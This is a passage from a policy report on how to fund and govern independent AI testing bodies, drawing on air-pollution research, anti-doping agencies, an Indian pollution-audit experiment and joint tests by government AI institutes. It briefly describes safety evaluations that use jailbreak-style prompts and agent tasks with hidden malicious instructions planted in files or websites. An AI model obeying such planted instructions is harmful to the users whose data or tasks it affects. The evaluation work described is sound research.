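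HEI's task is also easier than an AI testing body's in one respect. It mostly studies pollutants, such as ozone or diesel exhaust, which many companies' vehicles produce, so an unwelcome finding affects the whole industry and gives no company an advantage over its rivals. A report that one developer's model is more dangerous than another's would give the second developer an advantage.

### The reanalysis of two studies on deaths from air pollution

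HEI faced its best-known test after the EPA set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Two studies had supplied much of the evidence for those limits. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed about 8,000 people for more than a decade and found that the death rate in the dirtiest city was 26% higher than in the cleanest. The other used American Cancer Society data on people in many more cities. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned both studies and asked to see the data.

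Harvard refused to publish its data because it had promised the participants confidentiality. When Douglas Dockery, who ran the study, arrived to testify in Congress in 1997, protesters in white laboratory coats accused Harvard of keeping secrets, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds*. An industry-backed group had hired them. But The Harvard Crimson's *Researchers Refuse to Release Data* reported that the EPA's administrator, Carol Browner, also wanted the data released. Dockery offered to let other researchers analyse the data in Boston.

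Harvard and the American Cancer Society then asked HEI to organise a reanalysis, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). They gave its team access to the data, and the EPA, industry and Congress supported the plan. HEI suited carmakers because they could expect a fairer hearing from an institute they partly funded than from the agency that regulated them. It suited the EPA, which also funded it and had helped to choose its directors. Harvard could let one team see the records under a promise of confidentiality instead of giving them to everybody.

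Daniel Krewski led the reanalysis, which had two parts. His team first checked a sample of the original data and reproduced the published results. Among 250 records in the Six Cities data, they found two discrepancies in dates of death and two in causes of death. Discrepancies were more common in participants' answers about their jobs. Of 249 questionnaires, 14 had a discrepancy about exposure to dust and 15 had one about exposure to fumes.

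Reproducing a number shows only that the original researchers calculated it correctly. In the second part, the team tested whether the result depended on the original choice of method. It tried other statistical models and took account of other pollutants, climate, and social and economic conditions. The link between fine particles and deaths largely held, but pollution carried less risk for people with more education, and sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths. HEI published the sulphur dioxide result with the others, although it complicated the case for a rule about particles by raising the possibility that another pollutant accounted for some of the harm.

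The reanalysis used the same people and cities as the original studies, so it couldn't show whether the result would hold elsewhere. The report appeared in July 2000, three years after the EPA had set its limits, and it didn't end the political argument. In 2013 the chairman of the House science committee subpoenaed the same data, which he wanted to give to other scientists (*Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data*, Physics Today, 2013).

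A developer's model weights pose a similar problem to Harvard's health records, because the owner has good reason to keep them private and outsiders have good reason not to take its word. HEI's solution, letting a single team accepted by both sides work with the confidential material, could suit AI testing well. But three years would be far too slow, so a testing body would need to settle who can see the model before any dispute began.

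### HEI's government funding in 2025 and 2026

HEI's income has moved away from the equal split. Its accounts show the following, in millions of dollars:

| Income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core air pollution programme | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Industry | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Other | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 13.0 | 13.3 |

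The EPA paid 10% more in total, but its support for the core programme fell by almost half. The extra money was for energy research, which at HEI has mainly covered oil and gas extraction. As with CGIAR's earmarked grants, a funder with no vote on individual studies can still change what an institute works on, although a scientific committee reviews HEI's energy research.

If all the industry money went to the core programme, the EPA's share of the programme's combined EPA and industry funding fell from 45% to 30%. The drop is smaller if some of that money was for energy research.

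Timing may explain part of the drop. The EPA gave HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), and another $25 million for the five years to March 2025, according to the EPA's *Health Effect Institute (HEI)*. The next grant began only in September 2025, so unless the EPA extended the old one, HEI had no core grant for five months, three of which fell in the 2025 accounts. The new grant is also smaller, at $15 million over five years, which cuts the average from $5 million a year to $3 million, or by 40% before inflation.

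HEI's financial problems began before the grant shrank. It ran deficits of $2.2 million in the year to June 2024 and $2.5 million in the year to June 2025. Its remaining net assets of $5.9 million equalled about four and a half months of spending, and donors had restricted $3.8 million of that to particular purposes.

The EPA's position worsened in 2026. In February it told Congress that it wanted to move money to close its Office of Research and Development. NEHA (2026), an association of environmental health professionals, published a letter opposing the plan. HEI's new grant comes from the office responsible for air and radiation, so the closure would not end it directly. In June the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed cutting the EPA's budget by $1.8 billion, or 20%, but the EPA had committed the grant's full $15 million when it made the award. Government support for HEI's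 core work has shrunk but continues, and according to the Health Effects Institute's *Announcements*, HEI was still hiring and inviting applications for three-year research awards in November 2026.

### WADA: seats for those who pay

Governments and sports organisations founded WADA in 1999, a year after French police uncovered organised doping at the Tour de France. WADA writes the World Anti-Doping Code, accredits laboratories and checks whether sports federations and national anti-doping agencies follow the code. The federations and agencies arrange most tests and decide most cases. WADA can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland if it thinks one of them has wrongly let an athlete off.

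The International Olympic Committee (IOC) pays the sports half of WADA's budget by matching government contributions. Governments divide their half by continent, with Europe paying 47.5% and the Americas 29%. The two sides have equal numbers of seats on the foundation board, WADA's highest authority, and on the smaller executive committee.

An equal split stops either side from outvoting the other, but it gives less protection when both want the same thing. For example, a government that has spent heavily on its Olympic team and a federation that wants to avoid a scandal may both prefer a doping case to end quietly. When the two sides disagree, either has enough votes to block a change the other wants.

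For WADA's first twenty years, governments and the sports movement took turns supplying its president. Sir Craig Reedie, president until the end of 2019, was also a member of the IOC. Many athletes and national anti-doping agencies thought this compromised WADA's handling of Russia, where officials had helped conceal doping. In 2018 the board approved reforms that required an independent president and vice-president and added independent members to the executive committee. Later changes gave seats to representatives of athletes and the national agencies.

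Witold Bańka, who had been Poland's sports minister, became WADA's president in 2020 after governments nominated him. WADA's rule covered only the posts a president holds while in office, so a former minister could qualify. An AI testing body would face the same choice about former employees of developers. Banning anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who understand the systems, while a rule about current jobs would let a director come straight from a company she was about to test. A compromise would be to require a waiting period of a few years and ban the director from holding shares in developers.

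### The International Testing Agency

A sports federation that tests its own athletes has a conflict of interest, since a positive test on a star damages the sport it promotes. To avoid this, federations have since 2018 been able to hire the International Testing Agency (ITA), a non-profit foundation in Lausanne, to decide which athletes to test and when, arrange the tests and handle the results. The ITA also runs testing at the Olympic Games for the IOC. WADA monitors whether the tests follow the code.

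Sport has separated three jobs that an AI testing body might try to do alone. WADA writes the rules, the ITA does much of the testing, and WADA-accredited laboratories analyse the samples. A laboratory receives a numbered sample without the athlete's name, so it has little opportunity to favour anyone. AI evaluators could likewise score some outputs without knowing whose model produced them, although a model's style might identify it.

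The ITA is less independent of its payers than this division suggests. The IOC helped to finance its creation, and the first board of five included one representative of the IOC and one of the federations. A federation also remains a customer, so it can decline to renew its contract or pay for fewer tests the next year. It cannot order the ITA to ignore a positive test, and WADA could appeal if a case ended wrongly. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat directly tested whether this kind of financial pressure makes inspectors more lenient.

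### The 23 Chinese swimmers

At a meet in China in early January 2021, 23 elite swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency concluded that they had unknowingly ingested it in food from their hotel's kitchen, where investigators had found traces. It did not suspend the swimmers or announce the results. WADA reviewed the file and decided not to appeal, and some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned of the case only in April 2024, when the New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD reported it.

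Travis Tygart, the head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, accused WADA of helping to cover up the positive tests. His agency and other critics pointed out that nobody had explained how a prescription drug got into the kitchen. They also argued that, even if contamination was the cause, the code required the Chinese agency to suspend the swimmers provisionally and disclose the case.

WADA replied that it had no evidence to challenge the Chinese explanation. The amounts were very small, swimmers from different regions had tested positive while staying in the same hotel, and some had tested both negative and positive within days, which did not fit deliberate doping. Its scientists had considered the evidence, and outside lawyers had advised against an appeal. Pandemic restrictions also prevented it from sending its own investigators to China.

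WADA then asked Eric Cottier, a former chief prosecutor of the Swiss canton of Vaud, to examine whether it had favoured China and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He reported in 2024 that he had found no sign of favouritism or outside interference, and that the decision was reasonable. He also found that the Chinese agency had not followed all the rules.

This is good evidence against the claim that WADA protected China, but it does not settle the matter for people who distrust WADA. Cottier had access to the files, but WADA chose him and wrote his questions, which did not include how the drug reached the swimmers. HEI's reanalysis was better placed to persuade doubters, because critics of the original studies supported it before anyone knew the results. An AI testing body could get the same benefit by appointing a standing complaints panel when it is founded, so that it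 would not have to pick a reviewer after being accused.

WADA's secrecy did as much damage as its decision. If it had published its reasons in 2021, people could have argued about chemistry and procedure. Three years later, they were also asking why they hadn't been told. HEI's rule of publishing every result with a commentary prevents this kind of suspicion. WADA can't fully adopt that rule because innocent athletes have a right to privacy, but it could publish its reasons without naming them. An AI developer whose model passed a disputed test has a much weaker claim to secrecy than an innocent athlete.

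### When a payer withholds its money

In 2020 the United States threatened to withhold its dues because it was dissatisfied with how WADA was governed. It did so after the swimmers' case, and by January 2025 it had not paid its 2024 contribution of about $3.6 million. WADA replied that under its statutes a country that had not paid could not have a representative on the foundation board or the executive committee, and Rahul Gupta, the White House drug policy director, lost his place.

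The US contribution was the largest from any single government but only around 6% of WADA's annual budget, so WADA could continue without it. The United States gave up its vote and did not get the outside audit of WADA that it was demanding. But it kept attention on the case and showed other governments that a dissatisfied funder might leave.

Funders have less reason to free-ride if they lose their board seat when they withhold money. But the rule also removes the board's strongest critic in the middle of a dispute, and the remaining members are likely to be more comfortable with how the body is run. HEI has no equivalent penalty. The EPA has no seat to lose, so it can cut its grant without giving up any formal power, except perhaps some influence over the next research plan and the choice of directors.

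Losing one payer would hurt HEI more, because the EPA supplied 56% of its total income in the year to June 2025. If the 19 vehicle and engine makers had provided all the industry money, they would have paid an average of $276,000 each, about 2% of total income. HEI could therefore easily survive losing one company but would struggle without the EPA. A body that gets half its funding from government is much safer if that half comes from twenty governments rather than one.

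The two bodies also differ in what happens to the other half. When the EPA's core grants fell, the companies' contributions stayed almost the same, so HEI kept most of its money but depended more on industry. WADA's funding works the other way, because the IOC matches what governments pay. The missing $3.6 million could therefore cost WADA as much as $7.2 million, unless the IOC chose to pay its full share anyway. Suppose governments and developers each give an AI testing body $15 million, and governments then cut their share by $5 million:

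| | Government money | Developers' money | Total | Developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $15 million | $15 million | $30 million | 50% |
| Developers keep paying | $10 million | $15 million | $25 million | 60% |
| Developers match governments | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million | 50% |

If developers match what governments pay, a government cut leaves the shares equal but doubles the body's loss. Matching would also give developers a reason to persuade governments to pay less, since they would save the same amount. A better rule would have developers pay a fixed amount whatever governments do, and would keep them out of decisions about individual tests, as HEI does with carmakers. Their share of the funding would then matter less.

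Longer funding commitments would help too. WADA collects dues every year, so a government can react to a single decision when its next payment is due. HEI's grants last five years, so a study can finish before its funder decides whether to renew. But the whole grant comes up for renewal at once, and in 2025 HEI had to accept a smaller one. Staggered five-year commitments from several governments would spread that risk. Paying in advance into a trust, like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board, would protect the money already there.

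## Gujarat's pollution audits: an experiment on who pays the auditor

The International Testing Agency's history cannot show whether its need for repeat business makes its testers more lenient. That would take an experiment that changed who pays the testers in some places but not others, then checked the accuracy of their reports in both. Four economists ran such an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that auditors filed far fewer false reports under a reform that stopped factories from choosing and paying them. But the reform also changed other things, so the new payment arrangement may not have caused the improvement.

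### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's regulator, oversees about 20,000 factories. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the factories most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each factory chose and paid. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent their report to both the factory and the regulator.

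The court had anticipated the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing a false report. These safeguards failed, and before the experiment the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

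Audit prices were also so low that many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. A proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($850). Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and some audit reports sold for as little as 10,000. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not do accurate work at a profit, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder.

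The readings themselves were stronger evidence. The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, and that 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When independent technicians measured again, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit, so factories spending just enough on pollution control to comply can't account for most of the cluster the auditors reported. Across all pollutants, 55.7% of the technicians' readings met the legal standard, compared with about 84.5% in the auditors' reports.

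### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
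- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The colleges did not compete for these audits.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'.

The researchers scored accuracy for each pollutant by subtracting the college's reading from the auditor's and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, a measure of how widely they varied. They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant agreement, and −0.5 meant the auditor's readings were half a standard deviation too low. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

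Nine of 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. The researchers could therefore compare a firm's reports on factories that had hired it with its reports on factories it had been assigned. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance.

### More truthful reports, and less pollution at the dirtiest factories

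The table shows the main results. Each range covers about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Measure | Old system | Change under the reform | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | −23.4 points | −31.0 to −15.8 |
| How far reports understated pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | −0.21 | −0.35 to −0.07 |
| Factories' actual pollution, in standard deviations | – | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
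| Readings actually within the limit at the end | 57.3% | +2.7 points | −2.6 to +8.0 |

False reports of compliance fell by about four fifths. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory it had been assigned than at one that had hired it, so better auditors joining the reformed system cannot explain the fall. Some false reporting remained. For particles, auditors in the reformed system put 39% of factories just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

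The effect on pollution is less certain. The estimate comes from a survey about six months after the last audits and depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old audit system. If the highest 1% of readings are capped, the estimated reduction shrinks from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, and the range of uncertainty around it just reaches zero. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping the readings because those factories had a record of violations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

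The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because they faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit could therefore ignore an honest audit with little risk, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

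### The parts came as a bundle

The experiment can't show what pooled payment would have achieved alone, because the sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some parts would work without the others. If factories still chose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if the fee came from a pool. Re-measurement would be a weak deterrent if leniency still won auditors customers. Without re-measurement, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe.

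Accuracy pay began a year after the other reforms, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. At the start of the second year, reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the trend at the other factories. The researchers attribute this to the new pay scheme. But they also reassigned auditors to factories that year, so the timing alone doesn't show which change caused the jump.

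The pool also differed from the one most people would want for AI, because the researchers raised the money and the factories paid nothing into it. In their report to the funder, the researchers proposed that the regulator charge factories to keep the pool going, which would be closer to a levy on AI developers. The experiment cannot show whether companies that paid such a charge would press for a lower fee or for more lenient auditors in the draw. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the people re-measuring pollution might eventually collude with the auditors.

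### What reputation and outside business do to client-paid judgement

Reputation might keep client-paid auditors honest, because an auditor needs to be believed to stay in business. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with 17 audit firms that factories had hired under the old system. On average, fifteen of the firms reported pollution below the true level, seven of them by a statistically significant margin. The worst understated it by 1.5 standard deviations, but a few were roughly accurate.

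The accurate audit firms seem to have survived by serving cleaner factories that wanted to prove they were clean. A factory whose auditor ranked at the 75th percentile for accuracy faced about 22% fewer costly penalties than one whose auditor ranked at the 25th. Accurate auditors also appeared to earn more, but with only 17 firms, that difference could be chance. Reputation therefore does most to encourage accurate audits at the factories that need them least. Similarly, an AI developer confident in its model may well hire a strict evaluator, while one with something to hide looks for a different evaluator.

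Many audit firms also worked as environmental consultants. In 2010, 44% of factories under the old system hired a consultant and paid an average of 34,000 rupees, much more than they paid for an audit. The reform did not restrict this consulting, so a factory could still reward a lenient auditor with consulting work. An AI testing body that assigned evaluators at random would need to stop them from selling advice to the developers they evaluate, at least for a few years.

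Credit ratings raise the same problem, because the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams' ratings of complex debt products within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Neither study assigned raters at random, so riskier or more complicated companies could account for part of the difference. But both results fit what happened in Gujarat, even though the ratings market has much larger and better-known firms.

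### Why more inspections did little

The economists also tested a simpler remedy, more frequent inspections. In a second experiment alongside the first, recently retired staff from the regulator made extra visits to about half of 961 factories. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that these factories received 3.1 inspections a year and the others 1.4. The regulator cited the first group for violations more than twice as often, but imposed costly penalties on it hardly more often. The paper concludes that the extra inspections increased compliance only slightly.

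Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong factories because they had chosen the factories at random. The regulator concentrated its own inspections on the factories it expected to be dirtiest. It visited some factories up to ten times a year and half of them less than once a year. In simulations, the researchers estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

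An AI testing body could therefore assign evaluators by lottery, so that developers can't pick friendly ones. It could then use judgement to decide which models to test, because most of the budget should go to those that seem most dangerous. That decision is one of the powers an empowered lead could usefully hold.

### From the experiment to state and national rules

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now chooses each factory's auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator has any say. Factories pay a fixed price. The new guidelines also require checks on the auditors' work, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State*. Adoption suggests that the regulator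 found the reform workable, but it did not test the reform's effect again, and J-PAL gives no figures for audit accuracy since then.

Software can assign evaluators by lottery, so that step needs no leader. Even a consortium of rivals could agree to a lottery in advance, because none of them would know whom it would favour. But someone would still have to hold the fees, hire the people who re-test and decide which evaluators are good enough to enter the draw.

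India's national government issued its own audit rules in August 2025. They provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, and create an agency to certify them and monitor their performance. Both state regulators and companies that want to check their own compliance can hire these auditors, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). If an auditor can inspect a company for the regulator one year and work privately for that company the next, some of the old incentive to please the client could return.

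### What AI testing would need to copy the result

Random assignment requires enough qualified evaluators. In Gujarat dozens of firms took part, and more auditors wanted the work than the researchers could use. AI has far fewer evaluators, with different specialisms, so a body might have only two teams able to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Picking one of the two at random would still take the choice away from the developer. Keeping each pairing for more than a year would make sense, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work.

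Misreporting may be less common in AI testing than it was in Gujarat, because some AI evaluators are non-profits. The economists expected fewer false reports from the engineering colleges that audit the very largest factories, since most of those colleges are non-profits and have more reputation to lose. But a Gujarati auditor that lost one factory could find another among hundreds, whereas an AI evaluator that upsets one of three or four leading developers may lose a large part of its income.

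Re-testing works only if honest evaluators get similar results. Suppose a model completes a hacking task 30% of the time. Two evaluators who each give it ten attempts will often get success rates 20 percentage points apart by chance. With 400 attempts each, they will rarely differ by more than about six or seven points, so a larger gap would need explaining. Both must also use the same version of the model, the same tools and the same instructions.

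Differences in skill are harder to allow for. The colleges and auditors in Gujarat used the same standard procedures, but a second AI testing team may get a higher success rate because it writes better prompts. Paying for agreement would then penalise whichever team was better at finding dangerous abilities. Paying for accuracy therefore suits fixed, automated tests, where a different result probably means someone made a mistake or cheated. For open-ended searches, it would be safer to pay a flat fee and have a second team search independently.

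The people who re-test an AI model also need access that the developer cannot refuse. The colleges could turn up at a factory unannounced, but an AI developer can switch off a model or replace it with a newer version. The contract would have to keep the tested version available for, say, 60 days and let a second team use it without notice. Re-testing is also expensive. In Gujarat, re-measuring a fifth of the readings cost about $180 per factory a year, nearly a fifth of the audit fee. At the same rate, it would add almost $200,000 on average to a $1 million AI examination.

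The regulator in Gujarat could close a factory that failed to submit an audit, yet in both years roughly 30% of the factories in the study submitted none, and many went unpunished. In a voluntary AI scheme, a developer that was randomly assigned a strict evaluator could withdraw. Founders could make that harder by having developers commit before evaluators are assigned and by publishing the name of any developer that later withdraws. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund would remove the developer's control over the fee, but the developer could still refuse the test unless a law or contract required it to take part.

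## Government AI institutes: joint tests among equals and tests bought under contract

Governments can avoid part of the problem with Gujarat's auditors by paying for AI tests out of taxes. A publicly funded tester doesn't lose income when a developer dislikes its report, although it still depends on its government. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to do this testing, most of them called AI safety institutes. The institutes belong to an international network that works much like a consortium of equals, but some of these governments also buy tests from outside specialists.

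### Ten members and a coordinator

The United States and Britain announced the first two institutes in November 2023. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, which the US and British governments now treat as its founding date. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. That is slightly more than the six to eight organisations Provan and Kenis suggest for shared governance.

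The founding statement set no specific goals and left open how the members would work together, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The statement suggested only that they might coordinate research, share resources and develop tests jointly.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the coordinator as helping to shape the members' work, which is a much weaker role than directing it. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute,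 the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get the best performance out of a model.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with founding the network and doesn't mention Britain's role. It also commits CAISI to advocating for US interests. A government with that aim is unlikely to let another country's institute overrule it, so a coordinator with little power may be the most the members could agree on.

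*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), an earlier and more ambitious proposal by Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, called for a consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators that could also help coordinate the response to dangerous results. They thought there were too few kinds of evaluator, that evaluators divided the work poorly and that some had bad incentives. As they proposed, testers from different countries now share methods and divide work through the network. But its members are all government bodies, companies attend some meetings but only as guests, and it has no agreed response to a dangerous result.

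### The 2024 pilot: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the three benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, that they used. All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model invents answers. Only the US institute ran the third, which covers 14 languages.

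The institutes wanted to find out what happens when several of them test the same thing, not to look for dangers. They knew that the first two benchmarks were probably too easy for the model.

| Institute | Mathematics score | Reading score | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before corrections) | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
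| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, asking for step-by-step reasoning |

The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap in mathematics scores to limits on how much the model could write and differences in how the software picked out its final answer. If the software cuts a model off halfway through a calculation, for example, it can mark a correct approach as wrong. Correcting these settings reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6.

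The reading scores were harder to reconcile because nobody had made a mistake. The institutes had deliberately written different instructions, and the American team had spent more time improving theirs. The institutes reported all three results and discussed the trade-offs, which is sensible research practice but doesn't produce a single answer. If a government required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a hacking test, scores like these would trigger the rule under the American test but not under the other two.

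The members could settle this without a director by agreeing on a rule in advance. For a dangerous ability, they could count the highest score any institute obtained, since a criminal would also look for the instructions that work best. The institutes suggested registering their methods before testing, similar to the written test plan that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

### The second exercise: Singapore runs ten languages

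The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, including requests for help with crimes and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the tests in every language, wrote the guide for human reviewers and led the analysis. Other institutes reviewed the answers in languages their staff knew. Japan and Australia also repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin, with slightly different computing set-ups.

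One institute ran the main tests, which removed most of the technical differences that had complicated the pilot, but reviewers still had to decide which answers were acceptable. Singapore used another AI model to score the answers, and human reviewers disagreed with its scores on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15.0% of those in Telugu, an Indian language. In these cases, the AI scorer had often accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

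National law also affected what counted as harmful. One prompt, about T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, was intended to test whether a model would help someone breach copyright. Canada's reviewers noticed that it no longer worked as a test in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. Even if a lead imposes one scoring system on everybody, the same answer may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

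On average, the human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches with English to real differences in the models' answers rather than differences between reviewers. But most languages had few reviewers, and each result came from a single run, so small gaps between languages mean little.

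Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests, and France supplied one of its benchmarks for them. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot three months earlier, contributed only comments on the cybersecurity analysis, according to the records that Adan and colleagues compiled.

### The third exercise: two leads and a shared starting point

In July 2025 the network published its tests of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The United States took no part, although it attended the network's meeting that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry. The hacking tests still used software that the US institute had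 written.

Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or website containing a hidden malicious instruction. One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks that Singapore ran. France tried a different model and a different scoring method, while South Korea varied model size and the randomness of the models' answers.

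Reviewers again found some cases hard to judge, and could disagree about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some made themselves choose between pass and fail, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on how to handle ambiguous tasks before the tests start. Using AI scorers did not remove the need for this, since they disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the scorer and the language.

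The hacking tests offer a better model for dividing work between equals. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, first ran the same tests with the same settings on two models. Each then changed different settings. In the pilot, three institutes had started with different set-ups and had to work out afterwards why their scores differed. This time they could see what each change did:

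- The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect on the success rate.
- Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference.
- More randomness reduced one model's success rate but not the other's.
- Doubling the amount of text that a model could process on each task barely helped, even though one model had often reached the original limit.

### A lead for each exercise

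The network had no overall leader, but some institutes led each exercise.

| Exercise | Leads | Other institutes that ran models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | None recorded |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan for languages, Britain for cybersecurity | Australia |
| July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and leaks, Britain for hacking | Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

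"Lead" was a fairly loose title. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also lists Japan as a leader of the third exercise.

Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any of them. Canada is rich, so lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The published reports can't show whether either country chose its role, and they may describe the leads' work in more detail than everyone else's.

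Singapore's authority came largely from running the tests on its own platform, which let it settle practical questions about settings and scoring. It was an empowered lead only in a limited sense, because it did not control the other institutes' budgets or staff. If a member had failed to translate its share of the prompts, Singapore could have left out that language but could not have moved the member's money to someone else. CARIAA's principal investigators had much the same difficulty.

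The institutes could cooperate this much without a permanent leader partly because the stakes were low. Most of the models could be downloaded, so their developers couldn't hold up the work by refusing access. The institutes were also studying methods and said the scores weren't their main concern. They would have more to argue about if they had two weeks to test an unreleased model and a bad result could delay its launch. The three exercises are good evidence that equals can improve their methods together, but little evidence of how they would handle a test like that.

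Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by October 2026. In the meantime, the network has published guidance and essays on questions such as how much evaluators should disclose. Members may find it easier to agree on a document than to organise a test, but they may also be doing unpublished joint work.

### The US agreement with Scale AI

Before changing its name, the US institute also tried to expand testing by agreeing to develop new tests with Scale AI, a private company that supplies training data to AI developers. Scale AI would then run the tests for any developer that volunteered. A developer could take them once and share the results with institutes in several countries. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive.

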